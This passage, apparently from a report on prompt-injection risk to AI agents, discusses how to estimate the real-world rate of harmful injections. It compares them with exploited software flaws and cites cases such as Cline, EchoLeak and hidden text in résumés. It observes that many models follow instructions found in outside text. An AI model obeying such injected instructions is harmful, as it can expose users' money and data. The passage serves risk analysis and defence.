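All four reasons could apply at once, and their importance probably varies between products. OpenAI's statement and Google's scan both suggest a shortage of capable attackers, at least up to early 2026. They are weaker evidence about private email and company documents, which Google's scan did not cover.

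### What software flaws suggest about the future

Ordinary software has a longer record of attacks than AI agents do. Security researchers publish tens of thousands of software flaws a year, but in 2021 the US cybersecurity agency CISA put the share of known flaws that attackers had ever exploited at under 4%. Writing a reliable attack takes work, many flaws affect software that few people run, and criminals who already have a working method don't need another. By this analogy, most of the injections that researchers demonstrate will never harm anyone.

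The 4% is a share of software flaws, not of companies or attacks, and one exploited flaw in a popular program can harm thousands of organisations. It is also a poor estimate of the chance that someone will attack a given agent. A software flaw is usually a specific mistake that a developer can fix, whereas many models tend to follow instructions in outside text. If a developer blocks one wording of an attack, the attacker can easily try another.

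Even a well-measured past attack rate may not hold in the future. It could rise because attackers can use researchers' published work, as apparently happened with Cline, and because people are giving agents access to more money and data, which makes attacks more rewarding. It could also fall, since newer models obey fewer injections and developers fix flaws like EchoLeak.

A rate and a count can move in opposite directions. In one of the collections Zhang and colleagues studied, the share of résumés with hidden text fell from about 1.5% in mid-2024 to about 1.0% in late 2025. The number of such résumés still rose, because the total grew faster than the share fell.

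An analyst can make an estimate more useful in later years by separating the number of attacks from the chance that each one succeeds. Suppose 100,000 agents go a year without any harm, and any harm would have been detected. This puts the upper limit at 30 harms a year per million agents. If attackers send ten times as many injections the next year, the limit rises to 300, even though no defence has become weaker. The limit per injection stays the same unless the attacks also improve, so it is the better figure to reuse, but the analyst still has to estimate the number of attacks again each year.
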